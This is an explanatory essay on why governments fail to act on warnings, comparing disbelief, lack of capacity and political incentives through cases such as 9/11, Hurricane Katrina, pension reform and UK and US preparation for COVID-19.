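# Do governments fail on emerging risks through disbelief or through lack of capacity?

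## What does it mean to fail through disbelief, or through lack of capacity?

Governments often respond late to dangers they were warned about. Researchers who study wars and disasters call this the warning–response gap, and they disagree about its causes. One explanation is that decision makers did not believe the warning. Another is that they believed it but lacked the staff, money, information or legal power to do much about it. A third is that they believed it and could have acted, but stood to lose by acting. The question matters for artificial intelligence because many of the harms experts warn about have not happened yet. The question is much older than AI, and its vocabulary comes mainly from studies of terrorism, war, hurricanes and pensions.

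Suppose two governments hear that a dangerous new virus will reach them within two months, and both do nothing. In one, the health minister thinks the scientists are exaggerating. In the other, the minister believes them, but the country has no laboratory that can test for the virus, no money set aside and no law that lets anyone close a port. The two failures look the same from outside but need very different remedies. The doubting government needs better evidence or a messenger it trusts, and if a donor built it a laboratory, it probably wouldn't use it. The ill-equipped government needs the laboratory, the money and the law, and another report on the virus wouldn't help it.

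### The terms

Belief is how likely and how serious a decision maker thinks a danger is. An official can be right about one and wrong about the other. Presidents Bill Clinton and George W. Bush both told investigators that they understood Osama bin Laden was a danger, according to *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's official 2004 report. The commissioners doubted that either president fully grasped how many people bin Laden's organisation, al-Qaeda, might kill, or how soon.

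An official's stated belief about a danger is what they say about it, and their revealed belief is what their use of limited resources, such as money and time, implies about it. The two differed widely on al-Qaeda. In the 1990s the United States put vastly more effort into containing Serbia than into countering al-Qaeda, and the 9/11 Commission called even the Serbia effort modest.

Priority is how a government ranks a danger against other demands on its attention and money. A minister can fully believe a warning and still rank it below many other problems. Before 2001, American diplomats had al-Qaeda on their agenda for talks with Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, but the agenda already included many other issues.

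Incentives are what officials stand to gain or lose, politically or personally, by acting or waiting. For example, James Pavitt, who ran the CIA's clandestine operations, remembered that covert action urged by the White House had got his service into trouble before, and he didn't want that to happen again.

Capacity is a government's means to carry out a decision. It has five parts, and a government can be well supplied with some of them and short of others:

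- Information. The acting director of the FBI did not learn until September 11 that his own bureau had arrested an Islamic extremist who was taking flight lessons, the 9/11 Commission found.
- Expertise. In 2001 the CIA's Counterterrorist Center won permission to add about ten analysts to its strategic work on al-Qaeda, then struggled to find them. The head of the new branch started work on September 10.
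- Money. Monnier, Benett and colleagues, in *Warning Without Response*, put the humanitarian sector's funding shortfall in 2025 at $32 billion, at a time when wars were multiplying.
- Organisation. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had a single agent in New Orleans when Hurricane Katrina broke the levees in August 2005. He reported that the worst case had arrived. Irons (2006), in *Hurricane Katrina as a Predictable Surprise*, concludes that the agency's leaders appear to have discounted or ignored much of what he sent.
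- Legal power. In a 1998 exercise, US officials imagined terrorists flying an explosives-laden Learjet towards Washington. The Pentagon could scramble aircraft, but it would have to ask the president for rules of engagement, and no mechanism for asking existed.

Authority, the legal power to compel others to act, is part of capacity but worth tracking separately, because a legislature can grant it in a single vote while expertise takes years to build. Officials also sometimes have authority and don't use it. When Katrina struck, the federal disaster plan had an annex for catastrophes that overwhelm state and local governments. The Secretary of Homeland Security could activate it but, as Irons recounts, did not. A spokesman later said the annex was for disasters that come without notice.

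### What counts as a warning

A warning is a specific, recorded claim, made to people able to act, that a harm is likely enough to deserve a response. Much of what looks like a warning in hindsight doesn't meet this definition. In late August 2001 the head of US intelligence, George Tenet, received a briefing on the arrested flight student under the heading "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". Nobody had asked the agencies to watch for flight training, so the news caused no alarm. It was a sign of danger, but it would have become a warning only if somebody had said what it might mean.

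Meyer and Otto (2016), in *How to warn*, make this distinction between signs and warnings. They criticize research on conflict prevention for putting too much weight on political will and treating the warning itself as unproblematic. The political scientist Christoph Meyer and his colleagues studied cases from Rwanda in 1994 to Crimea in 2014. They found that writers on the subject tend to overestimate how many warnings there were and underestimate how hard it is to persuade anyone (Meyer 2020, *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*). Many of the warnings were vague or hedged. Officials also hear warnings constantly, typically with a request for money attached, and they learn to look for what the person warning them stands to gain.

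Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism chief before the attacks, likewise testified that a warning of suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands of terrorist threats, or more. So the claim that a government disbelieved a warning requires evidence that someone clearly gave it one.

Even a plain warning can fail in several ways. In *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) distinguish between warnings that officials ignore, disbelieve, or do not act on. Capacity and incentives matter most when officials accept a warning but do not act on it. Monnier and colleagues, writing about systems that forecast armed conflict, call the gap between warning and response "purely logistical" in some places, because nobody has the means to respond quickly. They also blame cognitive bias, but think the larger problem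 is a reluctance to act, caused by misaligned incentives and low tolerance of risk.

### Three earlier schemes

Three well-known accounts of late response divide the problem differently. In *Predictable Surprises*, Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins propose that organisations must recognise a threat, prioritise it and mobilise against it, and can fail at any stage. The 9/11 Commission found failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. In *Governing for the Long Term*, a history of pension policy in four countries, Jacobs (2011) describes three hurdles for any policy that imposes burdens now for later benefits: electoral risk, prediction and institutional capacity.

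| Term | Bazerman and Watkins | 9/11 Commission | Jacobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Recognition | Imagination | Prediction (belief in the remedy) |
| Priority | Prioritisation | Policy | No separate hurdle |
| Incentives | Mobilisation, in part | No separate heading | Electoral risk; institutional capacity |
| Capacity | Mobilisation, in part | Capabilities; management | No separate hurdle |
| Authority | Mobilisation, in part | Management, in part | No separate hurdle |

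Mobilisation is the least clear-cut category. A government that cannot win a vote for flood defences and a government that has no engineers to build them both fail to mobilise, but they need different help. The category of recognition failure also conflicts with Bazerman and Watkins's definition of a predictable surprise. In a passage Irons quotes, they define it as a crisis for which leaders "unquestionably had all the data and insight they needed" yet failed to take effective preventive action. The first of their four traits of such surprises is that leaders know the problem exists and will not solve itself. Yet according to West's summary in *Best In Brief*, a recognition failure happens when leaders remain oblivious to an emerging threat, and a leader can hardly be oblivious to a problem they know exists. The definition also leaves out governments that had no data, so it excludes some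 shortages of capacity.

Bazerman's *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise* divides the reasons for inaction into cognitive, organisational and political ones. This division is more useful for telling disbelief from incapacity because its categories come close to belief, capacity and incentives.

The 9/11 Commission examined an actual government, and the failures it sorted under four headings overlap. Under imagination, for example, US intelligence agencies issued no national estimate of the terrorist danger between 1997 and the attacks, although such estimates are one of the main ways specialists' worries reach Congress and the wider government. A week before the attacks, Clarke was still asking, "Is al Qida a big deal?" Some officials thought of the group as a nuisance that killed about 20 Americans every 18 to 24 months, and no one made them debate those who saw something new. This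 weak belief came partly from a shortage of analysis, which is a lack of capacity. Weak belief also limited capacity. Washington tried to deal with al-Qaeda using Cold War institutions and did little to expand or reform them, presumably because the threat did not seem to justify the cost.

The commissioners noticed that agencies sometimes match their capabilities to their mission by "defining away the hardest part of their job". The command that guards North American airspace did imagine hijacked airliners being used as weapons, but only airliners arriving from overseas, which would leave time to intercept them. This habit makes disbelief and lack of capacity even harder to tell apart, because an agency that has what it needs for the job as it defines it never reports a shortage.

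Management failures included a lack of authority. In December 1998, Tenet wrote to senior officials that "We are at war" with al-Qaeda and that he wanted no people or resources spared. The memo had little effect. The head of the National Security Agency thought it applied only to the CIA, and CIA officials thought it was for everybody else. Tenet clearly believed in the threat and nominally led all the intelligence agencies, but he did not control their budgets, so he had no ready way to make them comply.

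The same government did mobilise once, for a few weeks around the end of 1999. Jordan arrested 16 al-Qaeda members who were planning bombings, and a US customs agent caught Ahmed Ressam bringing explosives over the Canadian border, apparently to blow up Los Angeles airport. The FBI, which usually shared almost nothing, passed on information freely, and local police and airport managers saw intelligence they had never seen before. Ressam's arrest was a warning shot, meaning a limited accident or demonstration that makes a larger future danger easier to believe. Public anxiety about the "Y2K" computer bug also helped the government mobilise.

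This episode is evidence against explaining everything by lack of capacity, since the agencies had the same staff and legal powers as a month earlier. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because a government might manage a short domestic alert without being able to remove al-Qaeda from Afghanistan, a much harder task.

Jacobs starts from a different puzzle: why any elected government ever accepts pain now for gains decades away. Electoral risk is a matter of incentives. Prediction is a matter of belief, but the belief is about the remedy. The effects of a long-term policy are hard to foresee, so a minister may be sure of the danger and still doubt that the proposed policy will work. More evidence about the danger would not remove that doubt. *Governing for the Future* (Boston, 2014) restates the theory as a set of favourable conditions, including general agreement among political elites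 that the policy will deliver and is unlikely to fail.

Jacobs uses "institutional capacity" to mean a political system's ability to get organised interests to accept a loss today for a larger benefit later, when they would rather push the loss onto someone else. This is narrower than having competent ministries with enough staff. *The Politics of When* (Jacobs, 2008) sets out the reasoning. An employers' federation facing rising pension costs, for example, could agree to pay more now to build up the fund, or it could persuade a friendly government to cut other people's future pensions, which costs the federation nothing in the short term. It will choose the cuts if it can get them. Paying now becomes its best option only if the people whose pensions would be cut have allies with the power to block the cuts.

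The theory predicts, oddly, that governments with less concentrated power should sometimes invest more. The two main cases fit this prediction. Margaret Thatcher had a large, disciplined majority in 1986, but her pension reform mostly postponed the painful changes, and its cuts to earnings-related pensions took full effect only in 2010. In the United States, where each house of Congress and the president could stop a bill, the 1977 reform brought the country's largest peacetime tax increase to date. The increase cost more than 0.4 per cent of GDP a year for the first four years, to build a surplus for later pensioners. Another American reform in 1983 followed a similar pattern. Two countries, with a shorter look at Canada, are a small sample. But the British government had more authority by any ordinary measure and invested less, so this kind of institutional capacity cannot be the power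 to act and is, in the terms used above, mostly a matter of incentives.

### Why incentives need a place of their own

A government can believe a warning, have the means to act on it, and still not act, so disbelief and incapacity are not the only possible causes of failure. Suppose a third country faces the same virus, and its minister believes the scientists, the laboratory works, and the law allows the port to close. The minister still waits, because closing the port a month before an election would be ruinous if the virus never came. More evidence might help a little, but more capacity would not change the decision.

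Maor (2019), in *Deliberate disproportionate policy response*, argues that inadequate responses are often intentional, whereas scholars had tended to treat them as mistakes or at least as unintended. Maor describes leaders who underreact to avoid blame, mostly when they are vulnerable to voters. Jacobs treats safety from voters as necessary for costly long-term policy but insufficient, because organised groups still influence what a secure government does. How strongly voters and lobbies push governments towards underreaction is an empirical question.

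Incentives can also be mistaken for disbelief or lack of capacity. An official who would lose by acting has a reason to doubt the danger, and to say afterwards that nobody gave a clear warning or that there was no money. Meyer, who is otherwise rather sympathetic to decision makers, advises "a healthy dose of scepticism" towards leaders' explanations of why they did not notice or believe a warning.

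### Overreaction

Governments also overreact. Maor and Tosun's *The Politics of Non-Proportionate Policy Response* starts from punctuated equilibrium theory, developed by the political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner, which holds that governments process information unevenly, so policy swings between underreaction and overreaction to outside events. Some overreaction is deliberate. In Maor's account, leaders overreact to please voters or claim credit, and an earlier decision to do too little can lead them to do too much later.

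An overreaction, or even the accusation of one, can make people doubt the next danger. The 2009 swine flu was much milder than expected, and critics accused the British government of overreacting. Meyer notes that many people still remembered this when the coronavirus arrived, and suggests it as one reason senior European officials may have underestimated the new disease.

Lack of capacity is a poor explanation for overreaction. A government without means can hardly do too much, whereas mistaken beliefs and bad incentives can lead it to do too much or too little. The risk of overreaction should also affect how critics judge a slow response. Waiting is sometimes correct, and the officials who set aside most of the threat reports on Clarke's desk were presumably right to do so. Inquiries seldom examine those decisions because nothing happened afterwards.

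## How can the historical record tell disbelief from lack of capacity?

A government may do nothing for any of the three reasons, so inaction alone does not show which one applies. The explanations differ in what should have come before the inaction and what should have ended it.

If disbelief was the cause, action should follow soon after beliefs change, even if staff, money and legal powers stay the same. If lack of capacity was the cause, records from the time should show worried officials who tried to act and failed, and better-equipped states with the same information should have done better. If incentives were the cause, action should follow a change in the political risk of acting or in who pays for it, such as when an election passes or another ministry agrees to cover the bill.

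In *The underlying causes of strategic surprise in EU foreign policy*, Ikani and Meyer (2022) compared better- and worse-equipped governments using two events that surprised the European Union: the Arab uprisings of 2010–11 and Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014. Writers on EU intelligence usually stress its weak means of collecting information. The EU treaties provide no explicit legal basis for running spies or intercepting phone calls, so the EU depends on what member states choose to share. But the United States and Britain, which were better equipped to collect information, did no better at foreseeing the two events, so this weakness does not explain the surprise. Ikani and Meyer blamed fragmented institutions, fixed worldviews, interference by member states and superiors' dislike of bad news more. Because fragmentation is a lack of organisational capacity, the comparison rules out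 only a lack of information, not a lack of capacity in general.

Information can still matter in other cases. After 2014 the United States got much better at collecting intelligence on Russian military plans, and it warned of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine four months ahead. This time the EU had the information, but Josep Borrell, its foreign policy chief, said that Brussels had been "quite reluctant to believe" the Americans.

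### A simple model

Suppose a government acts when

p × L × e > C

Here p is the probability the government assigns to the danger, L is the loss if the danger occurs, e is the share of that loss that action would prevent, and C is the cost of acting. The four governments below all face a possible loss of $100 billion.

| Government | p | e | Benefit of acting | C | Acts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
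| Convinced and equipped | 1% | 50% | $0.5 billion | $0.2 billion | Yes |
| Ill-equipped | 1% | 10% | $0.1 billion | $0.2 billion | No |
| Doubting | 0.1% | 50% | $0.05 billion | $0.2 billion | No |
| Politically exposed | 1% | 50% | $0.5 billion | $0.6 billion | No |

The three governments that do nothing need different changes before they will act. The ill-equipped government will act once it can prevent more than 20% of the loss. The doubting government would not act even with perfect equipment, because it values preventing the whole loss at only $0.1 billion. With its present equipment, it will act only once it puts the probability of the danger above 0.4%.

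A forecast of high enough risk could lead the ill-equipped government to act too. If the forecast risk were above 2%, preventing even a tenth of the loss would be worth the cost. So a government that acts after its beliefs change may still have lacked capacity.

C includes political cost. The politically exposed government would spend the same $0.2 billion as the others, but its ministers count the public anger as a further loss of $0.4 billion. The CIA's *Strategic Warning* describes an aversion among decision makers to "costly, unpopular, and otherwise inconvenient countermeasures". It also treats leaders' time and attention as scarce, so acting on a low-priority risk has a high C. A minister who expects to be blamed for a disaster also has a political reason to act, which partly offsets the cost.

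The variables don't correspond exactly to disbelief and lack of capacity. Capacity affects both e and C, because a government with no laboratory has to buy one first. Officials also have beliefs about e, just as they do about p. The minister in Jacobs's theory who is sure of the danger but doubts the remedy has a low e even with enough staff.

A historian also cannot look these numbers up. Friedman and Zeckhauser, writing about leaders' competence in foreign policy, observe that one generally cannot know how well a decision served the national interest without relying on value judgments or subjective probabilities. The model therefore helps sort explanations but is a poor guide to what a particular minister should have done.

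### Weighing the evidence in a single case

In political science, process tracing means closely studying the evidence about how one event came about. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes several ways a piece of evidence can test an explanation, and two are especially useful here.

A hypothesis must pass a hoop test to survive, but passing does little to confirm it. Lack of capacity, for instance, requires that the government lacked something the response needed. If a government vaccinated nobody while vaccine sat unused in its warehouses, a shortage of vaccine was not the reason. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports a hypothesis, while failing weakens it only a little. If a minister wrote before a flood that she expected it and had no money for the dyke, her memo would be a smoking gun for lack of capacity. The absence of such a memo would mean much less, because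 ministers write few of them and archives lose some.

The same clue can be a strong or a weak test, depending on what the investigator assumes. Collier's running example is the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a horse trainer dies from a savage blow to the head and one of the suspects is a timid man. His timidity clears him if the investigator assumes that timid men never kill savagely, but he remains a suspect if the investigator assumes only that they rarely do.

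Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, consider the named tests unnecessary, because evidence differs only in how strongly it favours one explanation. They would ask how probable the evidence is if each explanation is true. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

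In the flood example, leaving incentives aside, a historian starts out thinking lack of capacity and disbelief are equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. Then she finds the memo. She estimates a 20% chance of finding one if lack of capacity was the cause and a 5% chance if disbelief was. The likelihood ratio is therefore 4, which makes the odds 4 to 1 and raises the probability of lack of capacity from 50% to 80%. If she had searched and found no memo, the ratio would have been 80/95, or about 0.84, and the probability would have fallen from 50% to 46%.

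The 20% and 5% come from another scholar's example of a smoking gun, which Fairfield and Charman think is too weak to count as one. They suggest calling evidence "decisive" only when it is roughly a thousand times more likely under one explanation than under its rival. Evidence about officials' motives will rarely be that strong, so most conclusions have to rest on many weaker clues.

Much of this evidence comes from the officials themselves. Fairfield and Charman advise treating the fact that someone made a statement as the evidence, rather than the statement's content. After a disaster, a minister who lacked money will probably say so, but one who didn't believe the warning may well say the same thing, so the statement is only weak evidence that money was the problem.

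Claims of surprise need similar care. Ikani, Guttmann and Meyer (2020), in *An analytical framework for postmortems of European foreign policy*, point out that decision makers may unconsciously exaggerate how surprised they were, to justify not having acted. Analysts may understate their surprise, since it implies that they did their jobs badly. Two matching accounts may be little better evidence than one if the second witness got the story from the first, or if both read it in a newspaper.

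An EU official told Ikani and Meyer that a superior in Brussels had asked him to withdraw an outspoken report during the Ukraine crisis, so that the superior could claim never to have received or read it. If confirmed, this would be nearly conclusive evidence that incentives were the cause, because someone who thought the report was nonsense would have less reason to fear having read it. Ikani and Meyer heard many similar stories but could not verify any particular one.

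Fairfield and Charman admit that putting numbers on such judgments involves "a substantial dose of arbitrariness". The reasoning is still useful without numbers. In *A Seminal Achievement*, a review of their later book, Bennett (2022) recommends the book's logic even to researchers who prefer to work informally.

The flood example also assumes that only one explanation can be right. Zaks (2017), in *Relationships Among Rivals*, writes that mutually exclusive explanations are "exceedingly rare" in social science. Fairfield and Charman address this by dividing the possibilities more finely, for example into mostly disbelief, both about equally, and mostly lack of capacity. Larger studies can also combine explanations. Börzel, Hofmann and colleagues (2010), in *Obstinate and Inefficient*, used more than 6,300 violations of European law to test three explanations for why states break it: they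 benefit from breaking it, they are unable to comply, or they don't regard it as legitimate. They developed hypotheses for each explanation and then combined them.

### Four ways to go wrong

After a disaster, the signs that pointed to it look obvious and the others fade. In experiments described by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, people could not correct for this hindsight bias even after psychologists briefed them on it and encouraged them to compensate. A better safeguard is to establish what each official knew on each date before judging anyone. Ikani and Meyer built detailed timelines of who had claimed what in public, then interviewed 55 officials, choosing people with different policy preferences and ranks.

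Hindsight also makes it harder to distinguish foreseeing a harm from being able to stop it. Inquiries into killings by psychiatric patients in England judged 17 of the deaths predictable but only ten of those preventable, according to *Judgments of predictability, preventability and causation of mental health homicides in England*. The other seven reports did not explain why a death could be predictable but not preventable, which would have been the most useful information for a study of disbelief and incapacity.

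Studying only failures is another mistake. If ten governments that responded late were all short of staff, the shortage can look like the cause even when ten governments that responded promptly were short of staff too. Ikani and Meyer's study is open to this objection because they picked two cases in which the EU was surprised. They can show that the EU's hierarchy discouraged warnings, but they have no matching case in which a more open organisation did better. For the failures before September 11, the US alert at the end of 1999 is a useful success to compare.

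Speeches are weak evidence of belief, because officials can say they take a risk seriously without believing it. Inaction doesn't prove disbelief either, since officials who believed a warning may have lacked the capacity to act on it. Ikani and colleagues warn that a lack of preventive action is not a reliable sign that officials were surprised. A good response also doesn't prove foresight, since troops and rescue services kept for one emergency can often be used in another.

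Small, inexpensive steps are better evidence of whether a government believes a warning. A poor government that believes it can still ask for money, order a plan or request help from abroad. If it does none of these, lack of capacity is a much less convincing explanation, though incentives may still account for the inaction.

Finally, disbelief and lack of capacity can cause each other. The US military's signals intelligence had one Japanese linguist until 1937 and only a handful by the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. After the attack nobody doubted the danger, but intercepted messages were useless without people to translate them, and suspicion of Americans of Japanese origin made linguists harder to recruit. Bar (2025), in *Intelligence and the Unknown Unknown*, uses the episode to show how slowly intelligence services can shift to a new threat. A historian who looked only at 1942 would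 find a lack of capacity, but the shortage of linguists presumably reflected the low priority given to Japan before the war. Lack of capacity can also lead to disbelief, for instance when analysts stop sending warnings because they expect that nobody will be able to act on them.

### Four questions for each case

1. Who received the warning, and when? A warning in a government's files may never have reached anyone with power. The EU's intelligence centre anticipated key aspects of the Arab uprisings about three years early, but its paper had a narrow distribution.

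2. What did they believe? Minutes and letters from the time are better evidence than memoirs, and costly choices are better evidence than speeches. A record that a briefing took place doesn't show that the minister accepted it. Meyer notes that many experts are satisfied to be "heard and understood" and do not seek to have their advice accepted or acted on.

3. What could they have done? The answer depends on the staff, money, legal powers and time they had then. Ikani and colleagues give the example of peacekeepers and election monitors, most of whom are not on standby. A government might fully believe a warning that arrives a week before the fighting and still have no way to get them there.

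4. What changed just before they acted? A disaster is often the least helpful answer, because it can raise belief, loosen budgets and make waiting politically dangerous all at once. The best evidence comes from duller changes that leave the other conditions much as they were, such as a new measurement, a new law or a fall in the price of the remedy.

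## Before and during COVID-19, did governments doubt the threat or lack the means to meet it?

COVID-19 reached Britain and the United States in January 2020. Both countries had rehearsed a pandemic in the previous four years, and investigators later obtained many of the officials' own papers, so the record of what people believed, and when, is unusually full. The years before 2020 need separate treatment from the first weeks of the outbreak because governments then still had time to build laboratories and train staff, whereas by February they mostly had to use what they had.

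### Two rehearsals

Exercise Cygnus ran from 18 to 20 October 2016. More than 950 people from government departments, the National Health Service (NHS), prisons and local emergency forums acted out the seventh week of an influenza pandemic. In the scenario, up to half the population would catch the virus and 200,000 to 400,000 more people than usual would die. The scenario also assumed that the vaccine had been ordered but had not arrived. Ministers and officials held four mock meetings of COBR, the UK government's crisis committee.

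In a report that the government eventually released as Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020), the organisers concluded that the command arrangements were sound but that plans, policies and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". They listed 22 lessons. Some organisations had no written plans and relied on staff who remembered the 2009 swine flu. Hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local officials doubted that social care could support them.

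Exercise Cygnus began in week seven of a simulated pandemic, so nobody practised keeping the virus out or stopping its early spread. A minister confirmed in October 2020 that Cygnus was not designed for that purpose (Parallel Parliament, 2020).

The government said publicly that it had accepted every recommendation and that "actions on all 22 recommendations have been taken forward" (Department of Health and Social Care, *Annex A*). But an internal review from June 2020, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), counted eight lessons as fully addressed, six as partly addressed and eight as still in progress. One of the completed lessons was that the four nations' health ministers should hold joint meetings, which the reviewers noted were by then taking place about COVID-19.

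Some of the work was useful. Officials drafted a Pandemic Influenza Bill, which became the starting point for the Coronavirus Act 2020, and improved plans for handling large numbers of deaths. But they had paused the first recommendation, a single overall plan setting out who does what, to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal (Operation Yellowhammer).

That pause was part of a longer decline, which Heather Hallett (2024), chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, describes in *Module 1 report*. In February 2017, the prime minister, Theresa May, noted at a ministerial committee that pandemic influenza was the greatest risk the country faced. The committee asked for work on more radical ways to control transmission, but officials left this out of the work plan they drew up two months later. The committee never met again, and the board in charge of the work did not meet between November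 2018 and November 2019.

In August 2017 Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning unit, wrote to the national security adviser that the main risk to the programme was "notable resource pressures" in the Department of Health. This is strong evidence of a lack of capacity. The shortage was real, but it followed from the priority ministers gave to leaving the EU, where they faced a fixed date and an angry electorate. The government did have emergency planners, but it had assigned 56 of the unit's 94 full-time posts to a no-deal exit, according to the National Audit Office's *The government's preparedness for the COVID-19 pandemic*. The same auditors found that officials had put off a pandemic flu exercise due in 2019–20 to free people for that work, as reported in ITV News' *Pandemic plans 'not adequate' and 'not fully implemented' when Covid hit* (2021).

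The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran the later American exercise, Crimson Contagion, in four stages between January and August 2019, according to the schedule that the City of Chicago (2019) presented to its board of health. In the scenario, tourists carried a new influenza from China, and 110 million Americans were expected to fall ill. Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, gives the draft report's other figures as 7.7 million people in hospital and 586,000 dead. It also lists the main findings: the federal government lacked the money to respond to a severe pandemic, participants were unsure which agency did what, and HHS struggled to give hospitals accurate information.

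The official version of HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) became public only in September 2020, after a freedom of information request. The *New York Times* had already obtained the draft and reported that the Trump administration did little about many of the lessons, and HuffPost repeated the criticism. The White House responded by pointing to an executive order on influenza vaccines.

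The charge is fair, but it is weak evidence of whether the government doubted the threat. The draft is dated October 2019, about two months before the outbreak in Wuhan came to light, which was too little time to build a mask industry. The government also had plans. The US Government Accountability Office's *Biodefense* (2021) found that the main departments had developed a range of joint plans for biological incidents.

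### The wrong pandemic

Hallett's best-known finding is that the UK "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The country's only pandemic strategy, written in 2011, was for influenza. British officials believed in that danger. The strategy assumed that half the population would have symptoms and 2.5% of those people would die, which comes to 837,500 deaths in a population of 67 million. Its stated aim was to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 additional deaths in as little as 15 weeks.

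Officials assumed that containing the virus, abroad or on arrival, would almost certainly be impossible, so they planned for illness and deaths and gave little thought to preventing infections. In the model p × L × e > C, they put p and L high, but e for containment close to zero. This doubt about the remedy is Jacobs's problem of prediction.

Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the Inquiry that this "flawed doctrine" was a bigger error than planning for influenza instead of a coronavirus. This view suits him because he inherited the doctrine, though he had 18 months to change it. But he is probably right, because Britain would also have needed to try to slow an influenza as deadly as the one in the plan, and it had never practised doing so.

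For diseases other than influenza, officials expected small outbreaks. The government's 2017 public risk register put the likely toll of a new infectious disease at up to 100 deaths. A separate programme for such diseases, set up during the Ebola epidemic of 2013–16, had four treatment centres for airborne infections, with two beds each. Public Health England, the agency responsible for testing, considered a few hundred cases "large scale". Neither these plans nor those for influenza covered a pandemic like COVID-19, and Hallett received no adequate explanation for this gap.

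In February 2016 health officials held Exercise Alice, which simulated an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a deadly coronavirus disease, with 50 confirmed cases in England and 650 contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had handled its outbreak the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. They agreed on 12 actions, including a test that laboratories could scale up, a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation, and a briefing paper on South Korea. Nobody was assigned to carry them out. The health department completed neither the briefing paper nor a quarantine plan, and it shelved a study of East Asian quarantine methods in a "workload prioritisation exercise".

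The briefing paper would have taken one official a few weeks, so a shortage of money or staff is a weak explanation for its absence. A lack of information doesn't explain it either, since the officials knew which country to ask about.

Poor organisation explains more of the failure. The Independent's *Revealed* reports that Britain already had a plan for a coronavirus outbreak, but one source said it went "missing" soon after it was submitted, and another recalled ministers "starting from scratch" in February and March 2020. David King, a former chief scientific adviser who had helped develop the plan, believes it would have saved tens of thousands of lives. Nobody can check that, and he has an interest in the plan's reputation.

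Ministers also had too much faith in their own preparations, and a minister who wrongly believes the country is equipped has no reason to build the missing capacity. Hancock said he was reassured to hear that a board was following up Cygnus, because it meant that a properly resourced team was dealing with the matter.

### January to March 2020

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) learned of the outbreak on 30 December 2019, according to the majority report of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022). BBC News' *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* dates the first alert in Britain to 2 January. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that he was very worried from about 8 January.

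In the week of 20 January the United States confirmed its first case, and President Donald Trump told a television interviewer that the country had it "totally under control". On 21 January Woolhouse emailed his concerns to Jeremy Farrar, director of the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity. Within days he also warned Scotland's chief medical officer that the virus could infect half the population and overwhelm the health service, based on the World Health Organization's central estimates. Hancock told Parliament on 23 January that the risk to the public was low and that Britain was well prepared.

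Trump received two strong warnings the following week. On 28 January his national security adviser, Robert O'Brien, told him that the virus would be the biggest national security threat of his presidency, according to the journalist Bob Woodward's book *Rage*. The next day the trade adviser Peter Navarro wrote a memo warning that half a million Americans could die. On 31 January the administration barred most foreign travellers who had recently been in China. In London, Hancock chaired a COBR meeting on 29 January, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Extract of Minutes of the COBR Novel Coronavirus Outbreak (M)(2) meeting* (2024). Two days later Britain confirmed its first cases and left the European Union.

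On 3 February Boris Johnson, the British prime minister, warned in a speech on free trade that panic over the coronavirus might do needless economic damage. On 7 February Trump told Woodward in a recorded interview that the virus spread through the air and was deadlier than even a severe flu. Weeks later, he was still publicly comparing it to ordinary flu.

February 2020 was "a lost month", Hallett concluded in the statement accompanying the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*. The UK government did very little in the middle two weeks. The Cabinet did not meet during the half-term holiday, and Johnson chaired no COBR meeting all month, according to The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report*. Yet all four of the UK's governments knew that in a reasonable worst case the virus would infect up to 80% of people, Hallett said in remarks carried by the Californian broadcaster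 KION.

In the last week of February the White House asked Congress for $2.5 billion, half of it new money. On 25 February a senior CDC official, Nancy Messonnier, warned Americans to expect severe disruption to daily life, and share prices fell. The next day Trump said the number of cases would soon be close to zero, and put Vice President Mike Pence in charge of the response.

Johnson chaired his first COBR meeting on the virus on 2 March, and the next day he told reporters he had been shaking hands with everybody at a hospital. On 6 March Trump signed an $8.3 billion package, more than three times his original request.

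In the week of 9 March, both governments changed course. Britain stopped testing and tracing most people outside hospital on 12 March. Around then, one insider wrote "WE ARE NOT READY" in a notepad. By 13 March, officials could see that Britain had several times more cases than they had estimated. Trump declared a national emergency the same day. On 16 March both governments told people to avoid social contact, and on 23 March Johnson ordered people in Britain to stay at home. In the United States, it was mainly state governors who could give such an order, and California's governor had done so on 19 March.

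These dates suggest that lack of capacity doesn't fully explain the British delay. Britain gained few if any laboratories or nurses between 9 and 16 March, but beliefs changed and action followed within days. The law wasn't an obstacle either. Hancock's witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) lists draft emergency legislation among the areas where preparation was strong. Much of the early response also needed little equipment. For example, governments can ask people with a cough to stay at home without testing them. According to BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*, Hallett thought that such voluntary steps might have made a lockdown unnecessary if ministers had taken them before 16 March.

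According to modelling in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July. The estimate depends on how people would have behaved if lockdown had come earlier, but when infections double every few days, a week's delay is bound to do serious harm.

Johnson's own belief is harder to establish. His former chief adviser, Dominic Cummings, told a parliamentary committee in 2021 that in February 2020 Johnson regarded the virus as a scare story and called it the new swine flu. Cummings had left on bad terms and had his own record to defend. Johnson's diary for that February is better evidence, and it is consistent with Cummings's account.

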